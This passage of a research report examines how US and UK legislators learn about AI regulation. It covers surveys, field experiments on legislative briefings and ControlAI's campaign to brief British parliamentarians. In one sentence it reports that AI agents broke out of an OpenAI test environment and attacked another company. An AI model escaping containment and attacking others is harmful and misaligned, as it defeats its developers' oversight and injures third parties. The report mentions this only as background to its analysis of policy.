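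Other evidence on party is mixed. Parinandi linked AI laws to Democratic control of state government, but Jacobson and colleagues cite his research as evidence that unified party control does not seem to explain whether states adopt such laws, although the party and ideology of individual legislators matter. Parinandi also told the Niskanen Center that Democrats were becoming more hesitant to regulate AI as states competed for investment in data centres.

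By September 2026, the party leaders in the House openly disagreed about AI. According to NEPM's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies that wanted to slow down should do so without the government telling them to. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, called for "decisive congressional action immediately". Neither leader speaks for everyone on his side. Steve Bannon, an adviser to President Trump, and the progressive senator Bernie Sanders both want restrictions on AI. House Republican leaders have supported broad bans on state AI laws, a form of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Republicans who favour states' rights oppose these bans.

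### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 let researchers see whether a sudden rise in public attention changes officials' views. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials in spring 2022 and asked 504 the same questions in spring 2023. The officials served counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. CivicPulse, a non-profit that surveys elected officials, drew a new random sample each time, so the results show how views changed across the group but not whether any individual's views changed.

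Agreement that the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent. It rose from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats. The increase was larger among Republicans, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

Hatz and colleagues found almost no other changes. Officials' expectations about AI's effects on jobs, surveillance, democracy and the risk of war did not shift significantly, and neither did their support for any specific policy. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 per cent, but that question was also the outcome measure for a separate experiment within the survey, so the change is harder to interpret.

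The officials came to support regulation more strongly, but the harms they expected did not change. This fits the view that they had lacked attention to AI more than knowledge of it, since ChatGPT may have made AI seem urgent without teaching them much about its dangers. It also suggests that opinion can change without a disaster, because the launch of ChatGPT did no sudden, visible harm. But the comparison covers two years and has no control group, so Hatz and colleagues cannot rule out other influences.

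Slightly more than half of the officials did not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI (52 per cent in the paper's summary, 54 per cent in its results), while 30 per cent did. These are self-assessments, so they may understate or overstate what the officials knew. Most also thought their local government was unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, so they had little reason to study it.

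Republicans and Democrats expected much the same effects from AI, but Democrats were more supportive of most of the proposed policies. If Congress is similar, a Republican member may come away from a briefing convinced of a danger but still opposed to the usual remedy. However, the survey did not cover state or federal politicians, and it dealt mainly with harms such as misinformation and job losses. Seventy-two per cent of respondents supported rules to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair, but such rules are very different from limits on training frontier models.

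### What voters want, and whether legislators know it

Public opinion has itself become a reason to legislate on AI. In an AP-NORC poll from September 2026, 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the speed was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) also reports that about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. About 4 in 10 adults trust neither party on the issue.

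A CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September found less of a party divide. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that people wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it. Most also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China, so a legislator could cite the poll for or against a bill that slows American companies.

Much of this caution predates the AI incidents of summer 2026. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that in December 2025, 8 in 10 of 1,001 registered voters already preferred careful development to rapid progress. They disagreed about who should be in charge, with 28 per cent choosing the technology industry, 26 per cent state governments and 24 per cent Congress. The polls used different questions, so they cannot measure how much the incidents changed opinion.

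A House member also learns little about her own district from a national majority. To measure opinion by district, researchers at the University of Maryland surveyed 20,000 voters in 28 of the most competitive districts. Colorado Politics' *Survey* (2026) reports that majorities of both parties in Colorado's 8th district supported federal AI regulation.

Legislators may still not know what the public wants from AI policy. Parinandi thinks they have a somewhat better idea of what companies want, but he did not test their guesses against polls. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, measured public attention to AI with about five million Twitter messages, but people who post about AI don't represent voters as a whole. Congress followed that attention on economic matters, but politicians can notice a topic without judging opinion on it correctly. To test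 this properly, researchers would need to ask legislators to estimate support for a specific AI bill in their district and then poll the district with the same question.

### Congressional staff and the gap between opinions and votes

Several surveys of Congress question aides instead of members, and headlines can obscure this. Punchbowl News, a political news company, once summarised answers from senior aides under the title *Lawmakers want Congress to lead on AI regulation*. Aides' views matter because they do much of the work on bills, but they do not vote on them.

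In a survey by CNCT's Capitol Pulse, 96 per cent of Democratic aides and 77 per cent of Republican aides wanted the government rather than private industry to lead in regulating AI. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, published by a Christian ministry for congressional staff, gives an overall figure of 86 per cent, but this is the average of the two party figures, unweighted by how many aides from each party replied. HillFaith also reports that 57 per cent wanted a mixture of federal and state rules, with almost no difference between the parties. Many Republican aides therefore seem to disagree with their House leaders about preempting state rules.

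More than half of the congressional aides surveyed use AI at work regularly or sometimes, according to HillFaith's *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026). But someone can draft letters with a chatbot every day without learning how developers test models for dangerous abilities.

Far fewer aides expect Congress to act. In 2023, 13 per cent of the senior staff in Punchbowl News' recurring survey, *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, thought Congress was likely to pass AI regulation that year, the same share as for a marijuana banking bill. In April 2026, 11 per cent expected a federal AI framework to pass before the end of the current Congress. The president's party was more optimistic both times. In 2023, 16 per cent of Democrats and 11 per cent of Republicans thought passage was likely, compared with 5 per cent of Democrats and 18 per cent of Republicans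 in 2026. Lobbyists gave similar answers. Of the 173 surveyed for the January 2026 edition of Punchbowl News' *The Canvass K Street*, 21 per cent expected Congress to pass AI standards.

Staff answered these questions before the summer's incidents, and they might be more hopeful now. But an aide can want regulation while doubting that it will pass, or support regulation in general while disliking every bill on offer. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (December 2026) described several AI bills and drafts in circulation, some bipartisan, but no clear consensus on what a final law should contain or whether it should override state laws.

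Legislators also risk nothing by telling a researcher that AI should be carefully managed, but voting for a particular bill can lose them donations, a good relationship with party leaders or a data centre in the district. To see how often stated concern turns into support for a law, researchers would have to match each person's answers to later votes. Jacobson and colleagues promised to publish only aggregate results, so outsiders cannot check how many of the 65 per cent who wanted to start regulating in 2021 went on to vote for an AI law.

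## Experiments on informing legislators

A survey may find that legislators who know more about AI are keener to regulate it, but it cannot show whether the knowledge came first. Legislators who already care about a subject tend to go to the briefings and read the reports. In a field experiment, researchers avoid this problem by choosing at random which legislators or offices receive the information. If enough of them take part, the two groups will be similar in party, ability and prior interest, so a large difference in what they do afterwards probably comes from the information.

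Few researchers have run experiments on informing legislators. The best-known experiment about AI measured whether legislators' offices clicked on links. The experiments that measured what legislators did with bills were mostly about veterans, or children and families.

### Getting an office to look

In late 2021, the political scientists Schiff and Schiff and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices, nearly every one in the United States, to invite legislators to a webinar (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, 2023). The emails varied at random in two ways. Each contained a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, factual information with a fact sheet, or only a description of the think tank. Each also emphasized either economic and technological competition or ethics, which made six versions in all.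 An office counted as engaged if someone clicked on a link to further material, or registered for or attended the webinar.

Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories by 34 per cent, compared with the plain description. Offices responded to the ethical emails as much as to the economic ones.

These are relative increases. If 5 in every 100 offices responded to the plain description, a rise of 28 per cent brings the number to between 6 and 7, and if 20 did, to between 25 and 26. Schiff and Schiff's abstract and their summary for a London School of Economics blog give only the relative figures, so a campaigner can't work out from them how many replies to expect. Senninger and Seeberg's test with more than 6,000 Danish political candidates gives some idea of absolute levels. Of those sent statistics, 26.9 per cent opened them, and of those sent information about public opinion,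 26.5 per cent did.

A click is also weak evidence of a legislator's position. Clicking takes a second, and the person doing it may be an assistant, or a legislator who wants to know what the other side is doing. Very few offices went on to answer Jacobson and colleagues' questionnaire.

Offices in states with little experience of AI legislation engaged more. So did offices in better-staffed legislatures, which fits the view that many legislators lack the staff to follow a new subject. Schiff and Schiff point out that this makes it hard to inform legislators cheaply, because the legislatures with the least access to information are also the hardest to reach. But they could not assign staff levels or past laws at random, so other differences between the states may explain both patterns.

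A message that attracts attention may still fail to persuade. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that stories could reduce state legislators' support for early childcare policies. Schiff and Schiff did not measure what recipients thought after reading the AI emails, so their findings are not a good reason to conclude that briefers should tell more stories.

Legislators are sometimes uninterested even in information that should help them get re-elected. Kalla (2018), in *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, concluded from a field experiment that most state legislators did not care to learn what the public thought, and therefore misjudged it. However, Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, found that New Mexico legislators who were sent the results of a poll in their own districts before a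 vote on a spending proposal were more likely to vote with their constituents. The two findings are compatible if most legislators ignore polls in general but a few pay attention to a poll of their own constituents about an upcoming vote.

### A quarter of an hour on four bills

Adam Zelizer studied much more directly what legislators do with information. As a doctoral student, he persuaded the leaders of a Southern state's legislature to let him work as an unpaid intern for its veterans' caucus, an informal group of members from both parties. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) describes the experiments he ran there but doesn't name the state.

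In the 2015 session, Zelizer wrote one-page reports on 16 bills, nearly all of the veterans bills that members had proposed. Each report described the current law, the problem with it, what the bill would change and what it would cost. For each of 76 legislators, he picked four of the bills at random to explain in a private meeting of about 15 minutes. He told the legislators that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills. All 76 agreed to a meeting, and he briefed 74 of them in person.

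Zelizer explained some bills but not others to each legislator, so he could compare how often legislators co-sponsored the bills he had explained to them with how often they co-sponsored the rest. They co-sponsored in 41 of the 304 pairs of a legislator and an explained bill (13.5 per cent) and in 74 of the other 912 pairs (8.1 per cent), a difference of 5.4 percentage points. After Zelizer adjusted for some bills being more popular and some legislators signing more readily, the difference was 5.0 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 8.4.

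Why would a legislator sign a bill because someone had explained it? Zelizer's answer is that legislators dislike uncertainty, and he gives a simple model of this in *Supplementary Materials for "Is Position-Taking Contagious?"* (2018). Imagine policies as points on a line. A legislator's favourite is *x*, and she likes a bill less the further its result is from *x*, with the loss growing as the square of the distance. If she isn't sure what the bill would do, her expected satisfaction is

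−(*m* − *x*)² − *V*

where *m* is her best guess at the bill's result and *V* is the variance of her beliefs about it, a measure of how unsure she is. She supports the bill if the total passes some threshold. A briefing can reduce *V*, which always helps the bill. It can also change *m*, which may help or hurt.

One of the 16 bills showed how a briefing might reduce support. The bill's sponsor had made a drafting error that led powerful lobbyists to oppose it, and Zelizer's report mentioned the error. Legislators he briefed on this bill were about 17 percentage points less likely to vote for it than their colleagues, 93 per cent of whom voted yes, even though the sponsor had corrected the error by then. They were also 16 points less likely to co-sponsor it, although that gap could more easily be due to chance. Zelizer warns against reading much into one bill that he picked out afterwards.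 Still, a campaign that explains its own bill honestly should expect to lose some support if the bill has faults.

Another possibility is that the meetings only made legislators aware of the bills. Zelizer tested this by comparing bills that reached a vote, which every member would have heard of by the end, with bills that died in committee. The effect was about the same for bills that reached a vote (5.8 points) as for those that didn't (5.2). This is some evidence that the content of the briefing mattered, but both groups had few co-sponsorships.

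The increase came almost entirely from legislators who tended to agree with the bill's sponsor, judging by how often they had signed that sponsor's other bills. At the average level of agreement, a briefing roughly doubled co-sponsorship, from 5.1 to 10.7 per cent. It had almost no effect on legislators who rarely signed the sponsor's bills. Information widened the gap between likely supporters and everyone else, even on an uncontroversial subject like help for veterans. Zelizer could not assign political agreement at random, so he treats this pattern as consistent with the theory but not as proof of it.

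Group discussion may work differently. In a third experiment, a bipartisan caucus of first-term members discussed bills it had picked at random. Discussion increased co-sponsorship of those bills and support for them in floor votes, especially among members of the party opposite the sponsor's. Legislators co-sponsored fewer of the opposing party's other bills than their political views alone would predict, and discussion nearly eliminated this gap. The experiment randomized whole bills rather than pairs of a bill and a legislator, so its estimates of the effects on individual legislators are less precise. The result is also surprising enough to need replication before anyone relies on it. Still, it suggests that a briefer who can choose between ten private meetings and one bipartisan meeting of ten members should consider the bipartisan meeting.

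### What 100 briefings would achieve

In *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), a Niskanen Center podcast episode, Zelizer says that talking to 20 legislators convinced one of them to co-sponsor a bill. His figure of 20 counts each bill he explained to a legislator as a separate briefing. Each meeting covered four bills, so 20 briefings took only about five meetings.

Suppose a campaign explains one bill to 100 legislators like those in Zelizer's experiment. About 8 would have signed it anyway. After the briefings, 13 or 14 sign, so the campaign gains about 5 co-sponsors. The confidence interval for that gain runs from about 2 to about 8.

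The campaign may also gain signatures from legislators it never met. Most members of this legislature shared a suite with one or two others, usually friends from the same party and often from nearby districts, and their assistants worked in a common room. Zelizer repeated the experiment in 2016 partly to see whether a briefing's effect reached the other people in the suite. *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* combines the two sessions, which together cover more than 2,000 pairs of legislators and bills. A briefing raised a legislator's own co-sponsorship by 4.5 points and an unbriefed office-mate's by 3.5, an effect 79 per cent as large. Zelizer put the figure at about 60 per cent on the podcast, but Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*, gives 80 per cent, which agrees with the dissertation.

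When both office-mates heard about the same bill, each was 11.8 percentage points more likely to sign it than if neither had, which is more than the two separate effects added together. How a campaign distributes its briefings could therefore matter as much as how many it holds.

| How the campaign uses 100 briefings on one bill | Extra co-sponsors |
| --- | --- |
| One legislator in each of 100 shared offices, no effect on office-mates | 4 or 5 |
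| The same, with an effect on one office-mate 60% as large | about 7 |
| The same, with an effect on one office-mate 79% as large | 8 |
| Both legislators in each of 50 shared offices | about 12 |

Only the estimate in the first row is reasonably secure. Zelizer's estimate of the effect on office-mates was zero in the 2015 data and 6.4 points (standard error 3.0) in the 2016 data. Chance could explain the difference, but a campaign would be rash to count on the 2016 estimate. The estimate in the last row depends on 88 pairs in which both office-mates heard about the same bill, all from 2015.

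In the 2016 session, the lottery happened to give Zelizer's briefings a large share of the most popular bills, which inflated the raw difference in co-sponsorship to 16.7 points. Adjusting for differences between bills and legislators reduced it to 4.4 points, with a standard error of 3.7. That is reassuringly close to the first year's result, but the second year would not have been convincing by itself.

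In 2016 some legislators heard about the bills from an advocate for a veterans' interest group instead of from Zelizer. The estimated effect of the advocate's briefings was 0.7 points, with a standard error of 3.6, so the advocate could have been as effective as Zelizer or could have driven supporters away. The low estimate might worry groups that campaign on AI, because a legislator has more reason to distrust someone who wants a particular result, but it is too imprecise to show that advocates cannot persuade legislators.

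Extra co-sponsors also do not ensure that a bill becomes law. Explaining a bill to all 99 members of this state's lower chamber would raise the number of co-sponsors from about 8 to about 13, but only 6 of the 16 bills in the first experiment reached the floor. One of the bills that failed to reach it would have stopped extra military-training courses from using up students' state scholarships. Hardly anybody objected to the aim, but the bill would have cost at least $200,000 a year. Zelizer could not test whether briefings helped bills to pass, because he had briefed some legislators and not others on every bill.

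### Colleagues who know more

The effect on office-mates is an example of what political scientists call cue-taking, in which a legislator who lacks time to study a bill follows a colleague she trusts. Zelizer handed out his reports between weeks 5 and 8 of a session of about fourteen weeks. The legislators he met began to sign more bills in about week 8 or 9, and their office-mates began to do so only in week 10 or later. The effect on office-mates was 8.6 points for bills that reached the floor and 0.3 points for bills that failed in committee. Legislators seem to look for guidance when they are about to vote, so a campaign may gain little from word of mouth if its bill never leaves committee.

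Other researchers have found less of this influence. Zelizer recounts that Rogowski and Sinclair used the lottery that allocates offices in Congress to test whether having neighbouring offices makes members vote alike, and found no meaningful effect. The two results are consistent if members follow their friends rather than colleagues with nearby offices.

There is better evidence that members of Congress follow colleagues who know the subject. Christian Fong could not randomly assign expertise to members, so in *Expertise, Networks, and Interpersonal Influence in Congress* he used a quasi-experiment, in which events outside the researcher's control produce something close to random assignment. He studied members who joined a committee in the middle of a session, usually because someone had died, resigned or moved to another committee. About 95 per cent of open seats are filled at the start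 of a Congress, just after an election, when the agenda and the balance of power are also changing. Much less changes at the same time when a seat is filled mid-session.

Fong then looked at colleagues who had often co-sponsored the new committee member's bills, assuming that they trusted that member's judgement. He measured how often each pair voted the same way on the committee's bills in the Congress before the appointment and the one after, and compared the change with that among pairs without such a connection. On the podcast he said the difference was 3.9 extra votes in agreement over a session, between people who already agreed 73 per cent of the time. Using data from 1979 to 2015, he estimated that following expert colleagues accounts for between 5.4 and 31.5 per cent of all voting decisions. Members also followed experts in the other party, and they kept following experts as partisan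 conflict grew.

The range is wide. Joining a committee also gives a member influence over other people's bills as well as knowledge, and colleagues may vote with her to stay on good terms. Still, Fong's results are the best evidence here that expertise affects votes in Congress as well as signatures in a state legislature.

These experiments imply that a campaign should put more effort into a few members whom others already trust on technology than into meeting as many offices as possible. Those members may be hard to identify. A fisheries bill goes to a committee whose members know about fisheries, but several groups of members could claim to be the experts on AI. These groups may disagree, and then briefing one will mostly reach that group's friends.

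### Getting research into bills

Some organisations offer to find researchers for legislators without asking the legislators to support anything. In *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues report what they describe as the first randomised trial of such a service in the US Congress. It took place in 2019 and involved 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers.

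A project staff member first met each office in the treatment group and asked what it was working on in child and family policy. The project put together a small team of researchers who knew the subject, trained them in how Congress works and in the limits on lobbying, and arranged for them to meet the office. After that, the office could ask for a fact sheet, a witness for a hearing or comments on a draft bill. Offices in the control group got only publicly available research materials.

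Six months after the service began, Crowley and colleagues read the bills the offices had introduced and found 405 on children and families, of which 108 contained language drawing on research. About 23 per cent more offices in the treatment group had introduced at least one bill with such language, and about 21 per cent fewer had introduced one without it. The 23 per cent figure counts offices, though people sometimes report it as 23 per cent more bills. The paper's wording leaves it unclear whether the figure is in percentage points or is a relative increase. If the two groups were about the same size, the difference is between 6 and 11 offices.

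The treated offices were no more likely than the others to introduce a child and family bill. The service changed how offices wrote their bills, as intended, and Crowley and colleagues say they weren't trying to increase the number. Staff in the treated offices also valued research 7 per cent more highly than other staff did as a way to understand an issue. They didn't value it more as a direct basis for writing policy, or as support for a position they already held.

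Crowley and colleagues counted many things as research language, including citations of studies, statistics and calls for more research. An office could therefore improve its score by adding a clause that orders a federal agency to study something. The count does not measure whether the bills were any better. The trial does show that overworked congressional staff will use outside experts if someone finds the right ones and responds to what the office wants.

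Executives can act on information faster because they don't need to assemble a majority. *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), by Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, describes experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors were willing to pay for the results of policy evaluations and changed their beliefs after seeing the results. In one experiment, the researchers told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters.

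Even then, evidence often goes unused. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos followed up 73 trials in which 30 American cities had tested changes to their communications with residents. The cities later adopted the tested version in 27 per cent of cases. The strength of the evidence made little difference. Adoption depended most on whether the city had tested the change in a letter or message it already sent, because staff then only had to keep the new wording. Cities usually stopped sending letters that they had created from scratch for a trial.

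This is roughly similar to legislation, where an AI amendment can be added to the annual defence bill instead of needing a separate bill. But the cities had already run a trial of the exact change they were considering, which legislatures cannot do for most rules on frontier AI.

### From veterans' bills to frontier AI

The state Zelizer studied had 579 registered lobbyists working for 737 groups, none of which represented veterans. Only one of the 16 bills in his study received any votes against it. The chamber had no committee for veterans' affairs. It had closed a joint committee with the Senate a few years earlier, and co-sponsorship of veterans' bills then fell. His meetings therefore informed legislators who already wanted to support the bills and had nobody else to ask about them. Anyone who briefs legislators about a frontier AI bill can expect an opponent to visit the same office,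 perhaps with better data and probably with more staff.

Zelizer doubts that a one-page report would change a US senator's position on a subject as prominent as Obamacare. He also thinks legislators would take fewer cues from each other on prominent or contested issues because they would already know more about them. The state he worked in has a part-time legislature with few staff, while Congress has far more staff to read bills.

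Another difference is that Zelizer's briefings explained bills, while most AI briefings explain dangers. In his model, a legislator who learns what a bill would do becomes less uncertain about it and so more willing to sign. A legislator who learns that a future AI system might escape its developers' control has learned nothing about any bill, and she may become less sure what a good one would contain if the next expert she talks to recommends something else. This is a strong argument for bringing draft text to the meeting, or at least a specific request, though a text also gives opponents something to criticise, as the sponsor of the flawed veterans' bill found.

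Outside campaign groups also have less access to legislators, which is another reason to expect less. Every legislator accepted a meeting with the caucus's own intern, whose work the Speaker's office had approved. Many legislators will ignore a campaign group's emails, so 100 invitations will produce far fewer than 100 briefings. Those who accept will also tend to be the ones who were already interested.

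But legislators are probably less certain about AI than about veterans' policy, so they have more to learn. The freshman caucus experiment suggests that information can work across party lines, since discussion helped most with proposals from the other party. That may become harder on AI as party leaders take sides.

How well these results apply to AI probably depends on what legislators are asked to do. A bill ordering a government study of AI incidents, or requesting that developers report them, resembles the bills in these experiments because few voters would object, the cost is modest, and staff mainly need help with the details. An effect as large as Zelizer's seems plausible for such a bill. The trial with congressional offices is probably a good guide to how committees would respond to a list of AI researchers to call, although AI researchers disagree about the gravest risks and an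 office could pick the ones it likes. Licensing developers or limiting the training of frontier models would meet much stronger opposition, and nothing in the experiments suggests that a 15-minute explanation would overcome it. Tax letters are the poorest comparison, since a mayor acting alone could adopt them cheaply on the basis of tested results.

The experiments also measured only short-term effects, within a single session in Zelizer's case and over about six months in the congressional trial. They did not test whether a briefing in a quiet year still has any effect when a crisis comes, possibly years later, after staff have left and some members have lost their seats.

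Researchers have reasons to avoid the subjects on which evidence would be most useful. Zelizer chose veterans' bills partly because he did not want an experiment to influence a disputed law. He also needed permission from the leaders of both parties, who would be less likely to agree to a lottery that might affect a bill they were fighting over. The published experiments therefore mainly cover subjects on which legislators put up little resistance to information, so their average effect probably overstates how much information would influence legislators on other subjects.

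Nobody seems to have published an experiment in 2025 or 2026 testing whether briefings about extinction or loss of control change what legislators do. The 2021 email experiment is the latest on legislators and AI among the journal articles in Schiff (2026), *Curriculum Vitae*, which runs to April 2026. Campaigns report how many of the people they briefed later supported them, as ControlAI does with its sign-up rate, but without a control group nobody knows how many would have done so anyway.

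A campaign could create that control group by listing every office it hopes to meet, inviting a random half this spring and the rest in the autumn, and comparing the two halves over the summer. No office would miss out, and the campaign would hold the same number of meetings. However, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in support from 8.1 to 13.5 per cent, at the usual standard of statistical significance, it would need about 510 legislators in each half, and the House of Representatives has only 435 members. Zelizer managed with 76 legislators because he had 16 bills to ask about, while most AI campaigns have one request. The 50 state legislatures together have enough members, which is part of the reason Schiff and Schiff chose them.

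## A campaign followed closely: ControlAI's briefings of parliamentarians

No experiment has tested briefings about extinction or loss of control, but one organisation, ControlAI, has described its briefings in unusual detail. ControlAI is a non-profit with fewer than 15 staff that wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Since late 2024 it has briefed British parliamentarians one at a time and asked each for public support. Nearly all the figures on the campaign come from ControlAI or people who work with it.

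### From a cold email to a debate

A user called lgonza and a co-author assessed the campaign in a 2026 post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. They described five steps: cold outreach, briefing, sign-up, public statement and parliamentary action.

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began. García Martínez first looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, but this was slow, so she started writing to people who had shown none. More of them agreed to meet than she had expected. When someone ignored her first two emails, she kept writing, and some later thanked her for it. At the end of meetings, she tried to ask for the name of a colleague who might be interested.

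A briefing takes about 45 minutes, and usually two ControlAI staff attend. García Martínez does not expect anyone to take a campaigner's word that AI could cause human extinction, so she begins with the 2023 statement by AI scientists and company heads. She gives the parliamentarian the list of signatories to read and explains who the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are. She then explains how developers train AI models and why they cannot fully predict what the models will do. She points out that companies must show bridges, medicines and aircraft are safe before the public uses them. She also brings newspaper articles and cites a YouGov poll, run with ControlAI, in which 87 per cent of respondents wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release.

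The list of names is good for getting a busy person's attention, but it shows only that some leading scientists take the danger seriously, not how likely the danger is or how many of their colleagues disagree. In a comment under García Martínez's first account, a reader asked why extinction from AI was more likely than from asteroids or weapons of mass destruction. A parliamentarian who signed because of the names might struggle to answer that question.

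After the explanation, ControlAI asks parliamentarians to sign a statement. It then encourages signatories to speak about the subject in public and offers advice on debates, amendments and bills. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls a parliamentarian who stopped her halfway through and said, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" The parliamentarian added that people can go home very aware of a problem and still not know what to do. García Martínez now mentions possible next steps earlier in the meeting.

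### What a signature commits someone to

The British version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is three short paragraphs long. It says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It describes specialised AI as helping growth and public services, but says superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security". It calls for the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

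A signatory therefore endorses a claim about security and a request for regulation. The sentence on extinction only reports what others have said. Signing does not commit anyone to a particular bill, a ban or a vote. Labour had already promised binding regulation, so a Labour MP could sign without going against party policy, and an opposition MP could sign to embarrass the government.

The assessors rate this as a demanding request, and they are partly right. MPs and staffers who saw the text told ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". Signatories, especially the first few, risked looking foolish. But they risked little else, and a promise to vote for a licensing law would have been much harder to get.

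ControlAI's own programme went much further than its statement. In a 2025 reply to a reader, García Martínez said the group wanted an independent regulator and a licence requirement for anyone training a model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP). Cloud companies with enough computing power would also need a licence and have to check who their customers were. The regulator would have the power to prohibit superintelligence. In her second account, she said that she and her colleagues were discussing a prohibition more directly with parliamentarians who already understood the issue. The number of signatories therefore does not show how many parliamentarians support a ban.

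Even prominent supporters may have different aims from ControlAI. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the Labour peer Luciana Berger as leading the campaign. Asked what would count as success, she named serious investment in British AI as well as formal recognition of superintelligence as a threat, with guardrails. She also complained that Britain was falling behind in AI development. Wanting more British AI is consistent with wanting no superintelligence, but we can't tell from her signature which she would put first if a future law forced her to choose.

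A better indication of support for a ban came in September 2026. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a bill to prohibit superintelligence. By then, AI agents had broken out of an OpenAI test environment and attacked another company. The letter shows that dozens of parliamentarians would accept a stronger demand, but not whether the briefings or the attack persuaded them.

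### One in three, then one in two

In her first account, García Martínez describes briefing more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. She estimated that 80 to 85 per cent of parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One staffer thought that ChatGPT was useful only for chicken recipes and that even those weren't very good. A parliamentarian assured her that if a company built something too dangerous, its board would stop it. One in three of the parliamentarians she met signed the statement.

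Her second account runs to February 2026 and covers 140 introductory briefings, 126 with parliamentarians in person and 14 with staff only. The Commons accounted for 42 per cent of them, the Lords for 35 per cent, and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures for 22 per cent. She noticed no large differences between the parties. A background in computing, or earlier work on a problem that needs international cooperation, such as climate change, affected a meeting more than party did. The lack of large party differences fits the suggestion by Jacobson and colleagues that a new issue can avoid party conflict, at least while nobody has to vote on it.

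The assessors report that 125 parliamentarians had signed by 5 May 2026. They put the sign-up rate at 48.5 per cent, which covers only people who did not already support the campaign when the meeting took place. It excludes anyone who signed by email or before the meeting started. These exclusions cannot explain why the rate is higher than one in three, because everyone excluded had signed, and leaving them out would lower the rate if anything.

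The more likely reason is the passage of time, since some people who hesitated in early 2025 may have signed months later. By the second year, AI was also in the news more, and ControlAI could show new contacts the names of dozens of colleagues who had signed, some of whom were arranging the meetings. If ControlAI had briefed about 150 British parliamentarians by May 2026, a rate of 48.5 per cent gives about 73 signatures. About 25 of those would have come from the first 70 people by May 2025, and the other 48 from the 80 or so later briefings or from people who took longer to decide.

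The same arithmetic implies that about 50 of the 125 signatories were not won over in a meeting. The assessors attribute 5 to 10 signatures to emails from constituents. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 such emails, or at least 1,000 for each of those signatures. One reader of García Martínez's first account had argued that MPs would have no time for the subject unless constituents pressed them on it. García Martínez agrees that the emails helped MPs notice it. But meetings produced far more signatures, and most of the signatories who were not won over in a meeting presumably heard about the campaign from a colleague, the press or ControlAI's own emails.

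### Common knowledge

ControlAI expected support to spread in this way. It wants the danger of superintelligence to become common knowledge, meaning that parliamentarians know about it and know that their colleagues do too. An MP who privately worries about extinction may say nothing for fear of ridicule. Signing is less risky once she sees that colleagues she respects, including former ministers, have signed, and her signature then makes it safer for the next person.

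García Martínez describes three phases. The first ten or so signatures were the hardest, because ControlAI had no supporters to point to and was still working out how to explain the problem. From there to 40 or 50 signatures, support grew steadily with the number of briefings. After that it grew faster for the same effort, as supporters introduced their colleagues and meetings became easier to arrange. In early 2026 she wrote that the message was spreading "faster and faster".

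The counts support her up to the end of 2025, but not afterwards. One third of 70 briefings gives about 25 signatories in May 2025. The total passed 100 in December, according to California Insider's *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*. That is roughly 11 new signatories a month, or somewhat fewer if people had also signed by email before May. From December to May 2026, ControlAI gained about five a month. The British total was still "more than 125" according to Ahmed at the end of July and ControlAI's web page *Superintelligent AI* in August 2026, which gives the latest available count.

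The monthly number of signatures stopped rising, though it should have kept rising if each signature made the next one easier to get. Perhaps ControlAI had already reached most of the parliamentarians who were easy to persuade. It was also turning to other countries and to arguing for a ban, so its staff may have spent less time collecting British signatures. In either case, support could still spread among colleagues, but only until it reached those who disagreed or didn't care.

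### Eight other campaigns

To judge whether 125 signatures in 16 months was a lot, the assessors compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns.

| Campaign | What supporters did | Supporters | Time | Staff working on politicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ControlAI | Signed a statement | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | about 3 |
| People's Pledge | Backed a referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | about 12 months | 3–5 |
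| Zero Hour | Backed a climate and nature bill | 192 MPs, 54 peers | about 5½ years | 1–2 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | Signed a motion for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3½ years | 10–20 |
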